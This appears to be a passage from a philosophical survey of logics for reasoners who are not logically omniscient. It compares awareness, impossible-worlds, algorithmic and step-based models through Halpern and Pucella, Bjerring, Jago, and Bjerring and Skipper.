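The approaches with "no" in every column are interchangeable up to a point. Halpern and Pucella compare awareness, impossible worlds, algorithmic knowledge and syntactic structures. For any finite set of sentences, each approach has a model where the agent knows exactly those sentences, whatever the atomic facts. In the awareness model, she leaves no worlds open, so she implicitly knows every sentence, and the awareness list alone determines what she explicitly knows. In the impossible-worlds model, she leaves open one impossible world, where exactly those sentences are true. It follows that no principle specifically about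 knowledge is valid on any of the four approaches.

The equivalence fails if the agent must leave open at least one *possible* world. Both awareness models and impossible-worlds models then exclude anyone who believes both p and ¬p, since both would have to be true at that world. But only impossible-worlds models make X_a X_a p → X_a p valid. In Halpern and Pucella's models, the agent leaves open the same worlds whichever world she is in. If "she believes p" is true at a possible world she leaves open, then p is true at all the worlds she leaves open, so she believes p. In an awareness model, she can believe that she believes p without believing p, because her list may include "I believe p" but not p. The requirement makes no difference to syntactic structures or algorithms, because their truth clauses don't use the worlds she leaves open.

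Awareness models and models with impossible worlds differ much more once probabilities are added. Someone who has never tried to factor 8051 might reasonably assign a probability of one third to its being prime. In an awareness model, 8051 is 83 × 97 at every world, so the probability that it is prime is 0, whatever she is aware of. With impossible worlds, she can assign a probability of one third to the worlds where it is prime. The probabilities of φ and ¬φ may then add up to more or less than 1, and each need only lie between 0 and 1. This flexibility is a strong argument for using impossible worlds to model a person's own degrees of confidence.

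In other cases the choice depends on what the modeller knows. If Alice wants to know whether an eavesdropper has deciphered her message but doesn't know the eavesdropper's method, she can't write down an algorithm. She can instead use an awareness model in which the eavesdropper is aware of the message's contents in some worlds and not in others. Halpern and Pucella recommend awareness for missing concepts, algorithms for known limits on computation, and impossible worlds for an agent with a mistaken picture of the possibilities. Leo doesn't clearly belong in any of these groups. He has the concepts, the computation is trivial, and he has no mistaken picture of Sundays. A step logic describes him best, because he just hasn't taken the step yet.

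### No closure or full closure

A logic that allows any set of beliefs allows someone who believes "it is Sunday and the shop is shut" but does not believe, and would never infer, that it is Sunday. It is doubtful that such a person has beliefs, since people's beliefs normally help to explain what they go on to think and do. So it seems that a reasoner should at least believe whatever follows from her beliefs by a very simple step. But every proof consists of such steps. If she believes the axioms, and her beliefs are closed under single uses of modus ponens, then she believes the conclusion of every proof and is logically omniscient again.

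Limiting the number of reasoning steps doesn't stop an agent from believing everything that follows from her beliefs. If her beliefs include everything that follows from them in at most ten steps, they also include whatever takes twenty, because that follows in ten steps from things she already believes.

The problem also arises for impossible worlds. One would like to let a reasoner leave open *subtly* impossible worlds, where 8051 is prime, but not blatantly impossible ones. Jens Christian Bjerring published an argument in 2013 that this is hard to do. Here is a simple version:

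1. Take a world where every sentence is either true or false, but not both, and where some theorem φ is false.
2. Write out a proof of φ. Its last line is false at this world, so the proof has a first false line.
3. If that line is an axiom, the world breaks an axiom.
4. Otherwise the line follows by a single rule from earlier lines, which are all true, so the world breaks a rule in one step.

Every such world therefore contains a blatant mistake, so a reasoner who rules out all worlds with blatant mistakes is left with only possible worlds. Halpern and Pucella's recipe avoids this because Alice's worlds are incomplete. They settle whether each number is prime but leave multiplication unsettled.

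Jago accepts that rational agents miss some trivial consequences of what they know, but holds that it is never determinate which. The chain of trivial steps from the axioms of arithmetic to the factors of 8051 is like adding sand one grain at a time until there is a heap. A student can know the axioms and not the factors, so closure under trivial steps must fail somewhere along the chain, but we can't truly say of any particular step that she knows the premises and not the conclusion. This explains why closure seems right for each trivial step even though it can't hold for all of them.

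This is an attractive account of what it sounds right to say about a rational person, but some failures are determinate. If a student is working through a calculation and the bell rings after line 40, we know she didn't reach line 41. We can also say which step Leo missed. Jago could reply that Leo isn't fully rational while he walks to the shop, but then the theory doesn't describe ordinary people when they are inattentive, which is what a logic of imperfect reasoners was supposed to do.

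Bjerring and Mattias Skipper, in a paper of 2019, place the agent's competence in what she *can* infer. They add an operator ⟨n⟩, "after some n steps of reasoning". If ψ follows from what she believes in n simple steps, then ⟨n⟩X_a ψ is true, whether or not she believes ψ now. Their models use impossible worlds, and each step of reasoning adds a conclusion to the worlds she leaves open. For Leo this gives

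(X_a p ∧ X_a(p → q)) → ⟨1⟩X_a q.

Applying the principle repeatedly doesn't restore omniscience, because each application adds to the number of steps. Two inferences give ⟨2⟩, and a thousand-line proof gives about ⟨1000⟩, which an agent with time for only fifty steps can't complete. The principle also excludes an agent who could never infer p from "p and q", since ⟨1⟩X_a p would be false of that agent.

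This answer is better because it rejects an assumption behind the dilemma, namely that a competent reasoner must already have drawn the easy conclusions. But the theory doesn't constrain what an agent believes at any one moment, so someone may believe "p and q" without yet believing p. The number of steps also depends on which rules are simple for the agent, and a mathematician may see in one step what takes a beginner twenty. Finally, the formula ⟨1⟩X_a q is true of Leo whether he turns back at the corner or walks all the way to the shop.
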